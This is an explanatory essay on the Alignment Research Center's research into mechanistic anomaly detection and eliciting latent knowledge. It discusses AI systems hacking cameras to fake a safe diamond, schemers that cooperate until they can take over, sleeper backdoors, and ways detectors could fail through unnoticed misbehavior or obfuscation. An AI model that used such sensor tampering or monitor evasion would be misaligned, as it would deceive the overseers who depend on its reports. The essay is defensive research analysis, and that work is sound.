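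Many harmless facts are also constant in training, so a change in one can cause a false alarm. A model that has only seen dates up to 2023 would set off the alarm in 2024. A clever new defense against robbers might also set it off, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to tell such a defense apart from tampering by using two sensors.

False alarms are manageable if new cases come from the same distribution as D. Xu points out that if a mechanism never appears in a million trusted examples, it can't be much more common than one in a million, so a detector that flags everything new will seldom raise a false alarm. People can take their time examining each alarm and add the harmless cases to D. If the model has misbehaved, they can shut it down and retrain it on the input that caused the misbehaviour. This isn't enough if a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if people can't judge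 the flagged case.

Filan was also concerned that a broad enough description would cover both good and bad behavior. A model that is always waiting for a chance to take over is, in a sense, doing the same thing on day 3 and day 50. Similarly, "the AI system wanted the footage to show a diamond" might explain both a locked door and a hacked camera. Xu answers that explanations have to be more detailed, because wanting the footage to show a diamond doesn't make it do so. The explanation has to include the steps by which a particular action leads to a particular picture, and these steps differ between locking the door and hacking the camera. This is a good answer for heuristic arguments, which have to follow the calculation through the network, but it makes the explanations longer and probably harder to find.

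All of this assumes that the model didn't fool the cameras on any of the trusted plans in D. If it did, then fooling the cameras is one of the normal mechanisms, and the detector will accept it if it is common enough. Xu tentatively suggests starting with a version of the model whose weights are still random. Such a model can't carry out a coordinated attack on the sensors, so if its footage shows a diamond, the diamond is really there. Researchers could then check whether later versions get the same result for the same reasons. Xu thought the whole program would most likely produce nothing useful, but if it did work, he expected it to help with both deceptive models and ELK.

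## Whether anomaly detection can do without human concepts

Roughly speaking, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) needs a translation into human concepts, while mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) needs only a decomposition of the network. Nobody has to understand the explanations that MAD uses, but people still have to indicate what they care about by choosing the trusted data and the sensors.

### Explanations that nobody reads

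A computer can check a MAD explanation even if nobody knows what its variables stand for. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar doubted that it was safe to do without that knowledge. Suppose the predictor has no concept of a diamond, only a similar concept that people would reject if they understood it. An explanation π that uses this concept could account for the footage under every trusted plan. It might also account for the footage under a new plan that loses the diamond, and then the detector wouldn't raise an alarm.

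Christiano replied that he was willing to assume the model's concepts were as strange as possible, as long as they produced footage of stable diamonds. The detector searches for any part of π that accounts for the trusted plans but not the new one, so it doesn't matter if other parts account for both. He asked for a concrete case in which the diamond is gone but no such part exists. He couldn't construct one and tentatively believed it was impossible.

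A very crude predictor wouldn't be such a case. If its only relevant variable is "sparkling object at this position", the variable has the same value for a diamond and a glass copy, so no detector could tell them apart. But an honest reporter couldn't either, because the predictor doesn't represent the difference, and this wouldn't count as a failure in ELK.

Kumar then objected that the approach can't be falsified. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, but if the predictor knows this, the usual explanation doesn't apply. Christiano answered that people can often judge what a model knows without a definition of knowledge. They could look for a model that clearly distinguishes two mechanisms when no heuristic argument does, or one that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors when no heuristic argument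 distinguishes this from normal behavior. This answer is reasonable, but both searches will be vague until someone defines heuristic arguments precisely.

### Where the two problems overlap

MAD requires an explanation of only one behavior, such as forecasts that show a stable diamond, rather than a full decomposition. The explanation can leave out everything that makes no difference to that behavior. If the vault's predictor also forecasts the weather, the explanation doesn't have to cover how it does so. Johnston and colleagues use detectors to pick out anomalous training examples for people to investigate or discard, which doesn't require a list of everything the model represents.

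ELK may not need an explicit decomposition either, since people could use an honest reporter without seeing the model's variables. They would want a decomposition mainly to check that the reporter is honest.

MAD is also meant as an approach to ELK. It replaces the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" with "Does the footage show a diamond for the usual reason?" Nobody has to specify what a diamond is in the predictor's terms, because choosing trusted cases is more like pointing at a diamond than defining one.

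In another comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano suggested training a reporter to describe the consequences of a system's plans and using MAD to keep it honest. An honest reporter's answers are consistent because the facts they describe are consistent, whereas a dishonest reporter's answers might be consistent only because it is trying not to look inconsistent, which is a different mechanism.

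The detector would probably have to monitor the predictor and the reporter together. A human simulator has always worked out its answers from the footage, so its computation would look normal even when the cameras are wrong. The anomaly would occur earlier, where the predictor works out what the cameras will show.

### Good results with unusual causes

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted plans, but then a robber appears and the AI system stops him with a new defense. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. The Alignment Research Center considers this kind of false alarm much more serious than those in familiar situations, which people can reduce by adjusting ε, the share of trusted cases that might have bad causes.

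The commenter Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want an outcome to happen for an unusual reason. If they ask an AI system to cure a cancer that nobody has cured, there are no earlier cures to compare the new one with. Christiano replied that the patient may become healthy for a new reason, but should appear healthy on camera because the patient is healthy, which is the normal reason.

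In the interview with Filan, Xu similarly says the aim is for the diamond to be in the vault for any reason, but to appear on camera for the normal reason. He explains that the diamond stands for people who are alive, healthy and happy. If a meteor is heading for Earth, for example, an AI system should be free to deflect it in a way nobody has tried, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion. Filan is unsure what notion of a mechanism would separate these two responses, since both are new.

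A detector could allow new plans by checking only how a plan leads to a picture of a diamond, not how the system came up with the plan. Filan tested this idea with a story in which the devil appears and the system has to beat him at chess to keep the diamond. Thinking about chess would be new to a system that had only ever built walls, but the detector wouldn't examine that thinking. This is only a partial fix, because winning a chess game is also a new way for a plan to keep a diamond safe. Filan added that in a single trained network, researchers would first have to find where planning ends and evaluation begins. Xu didn't think this particular version was very plausible.

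A former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a harder example. A robber builds nanobots that grab the diamond. The AI system builds its own nanobots and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The trusted plans contain no nanobots. It is hard to see how a detector could classify this as the diamond being safe for the usual reason and still raise an alarm when someone tampers with a camera.

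This critic expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only in more unusual cases. The critic wasn't sure that this disagreement meant anything yet, because nobody had an algorithm that would settle it.

The Alignment Research Center points out that a system barred from using certain new mechanisms could still be very useful. It might find plans that no person could follow, as long as the diamond appeared on camera in the usual way. For deceptive alignment, it may also be enough to flag every new situation and have people examine it. This isn't enough for ELK, which has to give answers in situations that people don't understand. So MAD doesn't need to distinguish harmless novelty from harmful novelty when it is used only to flag situations for human review, but it does when it is used in place of a reporter.

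### Using two sensors

The Alignment Research Center's proposed remedy is to use a second sensor. With only a camera, the normal reason for the reading includes the whole chain of events that leads to it, and nothing marks the point in the chain that people care about. Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. Both sensors can then look normal in three ways:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, and both sensors detect it.
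2. A robber tries to steal it and a clever defense stops him, so it is safe, and both sensors detect it.
3. A robber steals it and tampers with both the camera and the plate.

The first two paths both go through "the diamond is safe" before they split toward the two sensors, but the third doesn't. The idea is to trace the readings backward to the point where their causal histories normally meet, and to accept any plan that reaches this point, however it gets there.

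Xu explains the method with probabilities. If the diamond is there in half of the trusted cases, each sensor shows it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would show it in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. Instead, both show it in 50%, because they respond to the same diamond. An explanation of the trusted data has to account for this agreement.

The sensors can also agree by accident. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly showing one. Both will be wrong in one in a million such cases. An explanation that ignores this possibility accounts for the trusted data almost as well as one that includes it, but it can't explain why the sensors agree when a robber has tampered with both.

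For a new plan, the detector therefore looks for a sub-explanation, a selection of the mechanisms in the full explanation, that meets two conditions:

- It accounts for at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted data.
- It accounts for each sensor's reading separately under the new plan.

The detector picks whichever of these sub-explanations accounts for the least agreement under the new plan, and raises an alarm if that amount is small.

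Under the clever defense, every sub-explanation has to explain the agreement. It must include the step from the defense to the safe diamond to account for each reading, and the step from the safe diamond to the agreement to account for the trusted data. Together these steps explain why both sensors show a diamond, so there is no alarm.

Under the tampering plan, the sub-explanation can include the effects of tampering on the camera and on the plate, but leave out that tampering affects both at once. It then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the detector raises an alarm. The robber's decision to tamper is also a common cause of both readings, but the sub-explanation can leave it out because it contributed almost nothing to the agreement on the trusted data.

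An explanation can cover why each sensor shows a diamond without covering why both do, because a heuristic estimator treats quantities as independent until an argument gives a reason not to. The estimator can track the probability that each sensor shows a diamond and leave out the covariance between the two readings, which in the trusted data comes from variation in whether the diamond is safe.

In Xu's toy example, a system can pull five levers at $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors show a diamond. A search for the cheapest plan that satisfies both sensors selects the last two levers for $2 instead of the wall for $3. The two-sensor check should reject the $2 plan and accept the wall, even if the system has never built a wall before.

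Whether this works for real networks depends on unsettled details of explanations. The Alignment Research Center thought it looked plausible for simple explanations, such as lists of covariances, but had mostly set it aside until the Center had a better account of explanations in general.

### What people have to choose

The two-sensor method doesn't require a definition of a diamond, but someone has to choose sensors whose histories meet at the diamond. A camera and a pressure plate both respond to any object with the right appearance and weight. If the predictor represents the object on the plate by those two properties, the histories might meet at "an object that looks and weighs like this", and a good replica would pass. A third sensor that measured how the object conducts heat could rule out glass. People would add it only if they knew that they wanted a real diamond and that glass conducts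 heat differently.

The choice is harder when the diamond stands for a person's well-being. The causal histories of a camera's and a heart monitor's readings might meet at "the person is alive", which leaves out whether the person is happy. More sensors help only if people can find some that happiness affects and can collect trusted cases in which the person is happy. The problem of extending a concept to strange cases remains, but people now specify the concept with examples and instruments instead of words.

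Sensors also change over time. Filan asked what would happen if an AI system kept the people who watch the cameras healthier and more alert, which would improve their judgment but also change how often they agree. Xu suggested making such changes slowly. If people add a sixth camera to a set of five, the detector ignores it at first. They use the first five to confirm that everyone is safe, collect a new trusted dataset with all six, and start again from that dataset. If they replaced all the cameras at once, they could lose the ability to check anything.

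### Tampering that is only half done

According to the former ARC researcher, ARC's later plan for telling tampering from harmless novelty relies on the tendency of incomplete tampering to make the sensors inconsistent. Suppose an honest plan is to lock the door and switch on the alarm. If the system skips the lock, the robber may take the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the plan is instead to make two cameras replay old footage, and the system tampers with only the first, that camera will show the diamond and the other will show an empty pedestal.

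A detector could therefore delete parts of a plan, use the predictor to work out what the cameras would show, and raise an alarm if any shortened plan produced inconsistent footage. The nanobot defense might pass this test even though it is new. People would still have to say which footage is inconsistent, but that is much easier than saying which new events are harmless.

The former researcher considers this a clever idea but sees several problems with it. A plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion possible subsets, far too many to try one by one, although an efficient search might not need to. It is also unclear how to delete an action from a plan written in a code nobody can read, or why heuristic arguments would be especially good at this. People could instead remove or change parts of the input at random and look for inconsistent forecasts. The researcher supports such experiments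 but doesn't see how they fit with the rest of ARC's research.

A plan can also tamper indirectly, by hiring people or building another AI system to do it. If only half of such a plan were carried out, it might fail to hire anyone, and then all the cameras would agree again. One could instead delete parts of the explanation, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. But the explanation of an honest defense also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and the critic does not know whether the picture would become inconsistent without them.

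Indirect plans also make it tempting to explain events by what people want. For example, shoppers expect food on the shelves because the shop has competent staff to stock them, and they don't need to know how the food arrives. An explanation of the footage that stopped at "competent people were told to make the cameras show a diamond" would apply equally to guards and tamperers. Xu's demand for detailed steps would prevent this, but nobody has said how much detail is enough when the steps depend on other people's decisions.

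The method can also raise a false alarm when the robber attacks the cameras. Suppose the AI system protects the diamond and every camera from him. Without half of these protections, he would reach half the cameras and the pictures would disagree, so the detector raises an alarm about an honest plan. The former researcher reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

### A model with one constant motive

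The same critic doubts that MAD would catch a *schemer*, a model that cooperates only as long as cooperating helps it gain power. As Filan had also noted, a broad enough description of the model's motive covers both its good behavior and its betrayal. A narrower description of its usual motive would separate the two, but could also cause false alarms about honest plans in new situations. The critic never understood why there should be a description that avoids both problems.

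Vikrant Varma raised a similar worry in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. If a model's deceptive reasoning influences its answers in training, that reasoning is part of the explanation of those answers, so a detector might later accept it as normal. Christiano's reply resembled Xu's point about the date check. If the model always decides to tell the truth on the trusted data, a sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth". This sub-explanation still accounts for every trusted answer but not for a later lie, so the detector raises an alarm.

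This works if the decision never varies on the trusted data. The former researcher adds that a schemer might already have misbehaved in small ways that nobody noticed. If it had lied in 1% of the trusted cases and the detector required a sub-explanation to account for 99.9% of them, treating the decision as constant would fail, and the detector might have to accept lying as a normal mechanism. Christiano's reply therefore answers Varma's version of the objection but not this one, which is about whether people can collect clean data.

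Charlie Steiner, another commenter, wondered whether the detector would need to be a second AI system, which might then need a third to check it. Christiano answered that the detector searches for an explanation whose quality a computer can verify. Such a search is easier to trust than another AI system's judgment, because a bad explanation would fail the check.

### Letting a slow model define the anomaly

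Because it is unclear what should count as an anomaly, ARC often studies a simpler problem called *safe distillation*. A trusted model, T, gives good answers but takes a very long time to reason. Researchers train a faster model, U, to solve the same tasks, but they worry that U might be a schemer. An anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The task is to detect these cases in about the time U takes to run, without running T.

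This definition removes the problem of harmless novelty. If T would approve of using nanobots, then U's use of nanobots isn't an anomaly, however unfamiliar it is. The task also isn't obviously impossible. U learned to solve the same problems as T, so U's internals may contain enough information to predict T's answer even when U gives a different one.

To find it, researchers would apparently have to match parts of U's reasoning with parts of T's, and the former ARC researcher is very pessimistic about this. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is the minimax algorithm, which works through every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but there is no reason to expect the network's activations to correspond to steps in that search. It might be just as hard to match a model that answers at once with one that reasons for pages. If T can also search the internet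 or consult people, an explanation of why the two agree has to include facts about websites and human behavior.

The critic concludes that a trusted model makes the question clearer but not much easier to answer. Safe distillation also seems to require a form of translation, in which U's variables are matched with T's rather than with human concepts. ARC reportedly regards safe distillation as a problem it would need to solve on the way to MAD. If so, MAD may depend on translation more than its unreadable explanations suggest.

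### What each solution would give the other

An ARC researcher who replied to these criticisms agreed that false alarms in MAD were among the most serious, and reported that Christiano still thought they could be resolved. More recently, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at ARC, describes MAD as an optional part of the plan that is mostly set aside for now. It says nobody has yet turned the hope behind MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of the writer's colleagues remain optimistic, but the writer can't say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

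If someone did solve either problem, the solution would help with the other:

| Solution | What it would contribute to the other problem | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| An honest reporter (ELK) | When the detector raises an alarm, people could ask whether anyone had tampered with the cameras. They could also check that the trusted data is clean. | A warning about changes that nobody thinks to ask about |
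| A working detector (MAD) | It could tell people whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason, and whether a reporter's answers have an unusual cause. | Answers to questions for which people have no trusted examples |

An honest reporter would remove most of the difficulty with harmless novelty, because people could ask it what the new defense does to the diamond. Xu told Filan that a detector that worked only in familiar situations might handle at least some deceptive models but would probably not be very useful for ELK.

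The overview also suggests that MAD could help people specify what an AI system should aim for. If a detector can distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone has hacked the cameras, developers could reward a system only in the first case. They would still need trusted examples of a good world.

### Ontology identification as a common frame

One alignment researcher argues that ontology identification connects problems that otherwise look different. In ELK, people need to know what the model knows before they can judge its plans. Developers have to express a goal written in human terms in an AI system's terms before they can give it to the system. If the system already represents human values, they have to find where it represents those values before they can make it pursue them. They can notice that a model is considering whether it could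 take over only if they recognize that thought in its activations. They also need to know what makes a translation correct before they can decide whether they have interpreted a neuron correctly.

The researcher used to think that a very good model of human irrationality might be enough to teach an AI system what people want. People make mistakes, so their choices don't directly reveal their goals, but psychologists might be able to correct for the mistakes. The researcher then realized that the resulting goals would still be expressed in human concepts, which someone would have to translate into the system's concepts. Anyone who could do that could use the translation for ELK without modeling human irrationality.

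A critic replied that a good enough model of irrationality already includes the translation. Suppose a person's behavior is d(U), where U is the person's utility function and d describes how the person, with all their biases, turns goals into actions. Let φ convert states in the AI system's ontology into states in the human one, so that the system's version of the goal is U_AI(s) = U(φ(s)). One can then define a new function d′ that first converts U_AI back into human terms and then applies d:

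d′(U_AI) = d(U)

Both sides predict the same behavior. If a person approves a plan because of a faked video, researchers can describe this as a gap between the person's concepts and the AI system's, or as a bias toward good-looking footage. The critic admitted that this solution was trivial and that the two approaches might not differ much in practice, because researchers would still have to connect human biases to the system's world model.

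The same critic suggested that ontology identification might be like the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Every successful method has to get around these theorems somehow, but engineers rarely make progress by thinking about them. The researcher answered that learning has worked well in many cases because the world is full of regularities, and that translating ontologies has no similar record. Ordinary training might still produce an honest reporter without any special effort, but counting on that would be risky without better arguments.

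Another critic wanted to work on inferring people's goals from complete information about their behavior. This critic expected any solution to that problem to also solve ontology identification, but didn't see how solving ontology identification would help infer goals.

The common frame seems most useful when people need an answer in their own terms, as in ELK, or want a system to pursue a human goal. It fits MAD less well. The researcher who proposed it accepts that someone who wants only to prevent deception might not start with ontology identification.

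## How hard it is to find explanations of behaviour

A detector needs an explanation of a behavior before it can check whether the behavior has its usual cause. A short explanation might not exist, or finding it might take far more computation than training the network did. Even with an explanation, there might be no fast way to compute which of two mechanisms produced the behavior on a new input. The arguments about these three problems differ in strength.

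### Whether there is always a reason

The argument that explanations exist rests on a conjecture that ARC researchers call the No-Coincidence Principle. According to this principle, if a system does something that a simple heuristic estimate makes extremely unlikely, there should be a structural reason for it. Suppose a circuit takes in a five-bit string and outputs a five-bit string, and no two inputs give the same output. If it shuffled the 32 possible strings at random, the chance that it would leave all of them unchanged is 1/32!, or about 1 in 2.6 × 10³⁵. If we found a complicated circuit that did this, we would expect its structure to explain why. For instance, the second half might undo the first.

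Smaller surprises may have only a partial explanation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of its research, considers a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple estimate predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. The explanation might be that different gates reuse the same inputs. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and about 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case, the best explanation is that only ten bits matter, and a computer has to count the combinations that give 1 because nothing further explains their number.

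ARC's overview also notes that a network with a very unusual property must have a shorter description than a typical network. This somewhat supports the principle, but there is no general method for finding an object's shortest description.

### Searching alongside training

In 2022, Christiano called finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, he gave his reasons for hope. One is that ARC needs less from an explanation than most interpretability researchers do, because nobody has to understand it and it only has to be specific enough to distinguish real events from faked ones.

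Christiano illustrates this with a neuron that represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Anyone who found it could explain why the predictor often forecasts a human face, and could also check whether a particular face belonged to a real person. Finding the neuron is the hard part of both tasks. He doesn't expect a real network to have such a neuron, but he thinks the same would be true of a messier representation.

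His other reason is that a precise definition would turn explanation into a search problem. If a computer can score any proposed explanation, it can search for a good one much as training searches for good weights. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion weights. If 175 billion numbers were enough to explain why the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output, an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. Training takes small steps instead of searching exhaustively, so the argument would have to apply to each step. Whenever the weights changed a little, it would have to be possible to update the explanation with a change no larger than that.

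Christiano admits that explanations aren't always smaller than models. The rules of the Game of Life fit into about 200 bits, but a regularity in how the grid develops might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. A search as large as the one for the rules would never find that pattern.

Running the model could reveal a pattern that helps explain its output. If a pattern emerges about once in every million cells and the model simulates a billion cells, the pattern appears about a thousand times. That may be enough to affect the output, and a search through a few million cells would probably find it. A pattern too rare to find this way would also be too rare to explain much. Christiano therefore conjectures that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model.

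This argument is a good one for causes that are common in the trusted data, which are the ones a detector needs to model. But the search must also distinguish the pattern that matters from all the other arrangements of cells that appear with it. Christiano claimed only that the conjecture was plausible and that he had found no clear counterexample.

### A test that some composite numbers pass

Christiano's hardest example of two mechanisms with the same output comes from number theory. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the *Fermat test* for whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether

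aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes pass for every a, and most composite numbers soon fail. For example, Sutherland shows in a lecture that 341, which is 11 × 31, passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3. A few composites, the *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime satisfies this trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, satisfies it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

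Suppose people know only the Fermat test and ask a computer for the smallest multiple of 3 above 3 that passes for every a. No prime qualifies, so the computer returns 561, a Carmichael number. In the vault, passing the test corresponds to footage that shows a diamond. Primes correspond to plans that keep the diamond safe, and Carmichael numbers correspond to plans that tamper with the footage. If safe plans become rare enough, a search for plans that produce good footage will mostly find tampering. The predictor might contain nothing that distinguishes tampering from safe plans, just as no step in the Fermat test distinguishes 561 from a prime.

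One commenter considered this a problem of capability rather than alignment, because a system trained without Carmichael numbers has had no chance to learn about them. The commenter's remedy was to add some to the training data. Christiano replied that he was worried about tampering that the system can already predict. The system correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, using the same reasoning as for honest plans, so it can search for tampering plans without representing why they work.

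For primes, better tests do exist. The Rabin-Miller test uses the fact that if n is prime and a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, the number itself must leave a remainder of 1 or −1. For n = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, as it could if n were prime. But 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves a remainder of 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1, 561 can't be prime.

People knew the Fermat test for a long time before anyone discovered a reliable and efficient alternative in the 1970s. A training procedure might likewise find the Fermat test but never the alternative, which is slightly more complicated. Christiano would like an automatic way to convert the first test into the second using only a little advice, such as a list of which parts of the calculation to randomize. The advice would have to be shorter than the Fermat test, so that finding it is no harder than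 finding the test was.

He knew of no case in which two mechanisms were clearly distinct and nobody had an efficient way to tell them apart. Even so, he gave about a 20% chance that some general principle of this kind is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The principle would have to hold for every possible circuit, including those that do number theory. The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence, because without a definition of "distinct mechanisms" people can't agree on what would count as a counterexample.

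### When labels would not be enough

If no efficient procedure separates tampering from honest plans, ELK fails too. Even if people had perfect labels for every plan, including the ones they can't understand, gradient descent couldn't train a direct translator, because no efficient one would exist. Christiano says it would then be wrong to talk of "eliciting" knowledge, since in an important sense the model wouldn't know that it was tampering. Interpretability wouldn't help either, because people would have no usable way to check a plan, however well they understood the predictor.

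The Alignment Research Center defends its focus on explanations by arguing that the cases where its methods for finding them break down look like cases where gradient descent couldn't learn the direct translator even from labels. If so, any approach to ELK would face this difficulty, not just anomaly detection.

The argument is convincing in only one direction. If people had an explanation that separated honest plans from tampering, and a quick way to apply it, they could tell the two apart. So if telling them apart is intractable, explaining them well enough must be too. But explaining them could be intractable even if telling them apart is not. A network can learn from labels to separate two kinds of case without an explanation of either, as the linear probes that recovered correct answers from quirky models did.

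One of ARC's toy problems uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors. In all the training data, a signal at the second sensor exactly 200 steps after a signal at the first is caused by one glider traveling between them. The task is to detect when two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. ARC expected ordinary training on labeled examples to solve this, but expected the problem to be much harder for anomaly detection, which uses only the normal cases. Finding explanations could therefore be intractable in cases where a reporter is still possible. Christiano guessed that an argument for the tractability of one would more likely than not extend to the other, but nobody has such a proof.

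If distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable, the remaining options rely on some other property of tampering. People could add so many redundant sensors that fooling them all would be harder than protecting the diamond. They would then only need to judge whether the recordings might result from tampering, and reject any that looked suspicious. Christiano was uneasy about this because the most capable systems would still choose tampering whenever it was feasible, so safety would depend on the defenders staying ahead. A second option is to make the sensors robust enough that no plan fools them by accident, then look for signs that a system is searching for ways to fool them.

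### A game between an attacker and a defender

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when the input contains a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors to study when a computer can detect an unusual mechanism. A model that behaves well except when it has a chance to take over resembles a model with a backdoor.

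In their game, F is a set of functions that answer yes or no.

1. The attacker picks a function f from F and a probability distribution D over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from D.
3. The attacker picks a second function f\* from F that gives the wrong answer on x\* but agrees with f almost everywhere else:

P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

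The defender can inspect the whole function and sample other inputs from D. The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise the game could be hopeless for the defender, even with a very simple class. Suppose each function in F accepts exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x\* could choose an f that accepts x\* and an f\* that accepts some other random input. The defender would then see an ordinary function and an ordinary input in both cases, because the attacker has removed a special case instead of adding one.

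With unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence depends on the *VC dimension* of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can give every combination of answers. For functions of the form "yes if x is greater than t", it is 1, because no such function says yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence is

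max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defense therefore works reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), and fails if it isn't.

The defender wins by learning a fresh copy of the function from examples and comparing its answers with the original's. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker can alter the answers to at most one input in a million. The defender collects about 200,000 examples of the function's behavior, so the chance that they include an altered answer is at most one in five. The defender then uses a known learning method to predict the answer to the suspicious input, with an average error rate of at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this many times with new examples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the input is probably the trigger. This strategy wins at least 98.5% of the time.

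The learning method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with input length. If an efficient algorithm can learn F from examples, an efficient defender can protect it with the same voting strategy. However, some artificial classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently. One example is a set of 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs. Any two of these functions differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* that is close to f and defense is trivial, but no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. Christiano and colleagues don't have a natural example of such a class.

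### Hiding a mechanism

Efficient defense is impossible for general polynomial-size circuits if *one-way functions* and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to rewrite programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behavior. According to ARC's overview, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

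In the proof, f answers yes or no according to a secret key, and its answers look random without the key. To make f\*, the attacker alters the key so that it works on every input except x\*, hard-codes the wrong answer for x\* and obfuscates the result. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but an efficient defender who looks at f\* can't tell that x\* is special or work out the right answer for it. Such a defender can't do noticeably better than guessing, even though the attacker changed only one of the 2ⁿ answers.

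This result shows that a distinction can exist and still be hard to find. A very short program that checks whether the input equals x\* would be a perfect detector, but the defender has no efficient way to derive that program from the circuit.

The theorem may not apply to trained networks. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a network could easily be obfuscated in a looser sense, as the difficulty of reverse engineering suggests. People who train a network can also record how its weights developed. That record might serve a similar purpose to the original key in the proof, which would let a defender detect the trigger easily.

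The positive results don't automatically apply to deceptive models either. In the game, the trigger is random, but a deceptive model's misbehavior depends on its architecture and training data. A defender who learned a fresh copy might also get a second deceptive model, because a similar learning process produced the first.

A detector that looks at the mechanism could avoid this. Christiano and colleagues describe one for decision trees, which check one input bit after another until they reach a leaf marked yes or no. If all inputs are equally likely, a path that checks k bits applies to a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them. Suppose the attacker can change the output on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The paths that x\* takes through f and f\* must then check at least 60 bits between them, or the two trees would disagree on more inputs than that, so at least one path checks 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000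 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf that deep, so the long path is almost certainly in f\*. The defender only has to measure the depth of the leaf an input reaches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

This is harder for other circuits. A detector could look for gates that receive a rare combination of inputs, but it would miss the backdoor in a formula Thomas Read found, where every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. The formula is equivalent to "either the first n − 1 bits are all 1, or the last two are", in which the first condition is a rare special case. Whether the detector works depends on which of the two equivalent formulas it is given, so the fact that decompositions are not unique is a problem here too.

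ARC researchers now plan to deal with obfuscation by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms. They compare this to describing AlphaZero by the rules of its games, its learning algorithm and a random seed. That description is short and determines every weight, but using it requires repeating all the training. A useful explanation might be a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run.

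### Estimating outputs from the weights

In 2025, ARC adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. The main use would be to estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one case. Anyone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each chance separately, using about three million inputs in total.

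*Competing with sampling* states the hope as the *matching sampling principle*. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that

running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

These are the running time and expected error of averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed about as much time as 10,000 runs would take.

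The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC hasn't defined formally. Roughly, its estimate can't rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with 100 input bits, but a hundred random inputs all produce 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/2¹⁰⁰, because the samples change the estimate for only those hundred of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Justifying a higher estimate would require an explanation of why the output is always 1.

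As stated, the principle could be satisfied by an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC rules this out by splitting the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and c has too many possible values for the explanation to list all the answers. A stronger version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation in about the time training takes. If finding the explanation took as long as training, developers would pay twice as much for a network with an explanation as for the network alone, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

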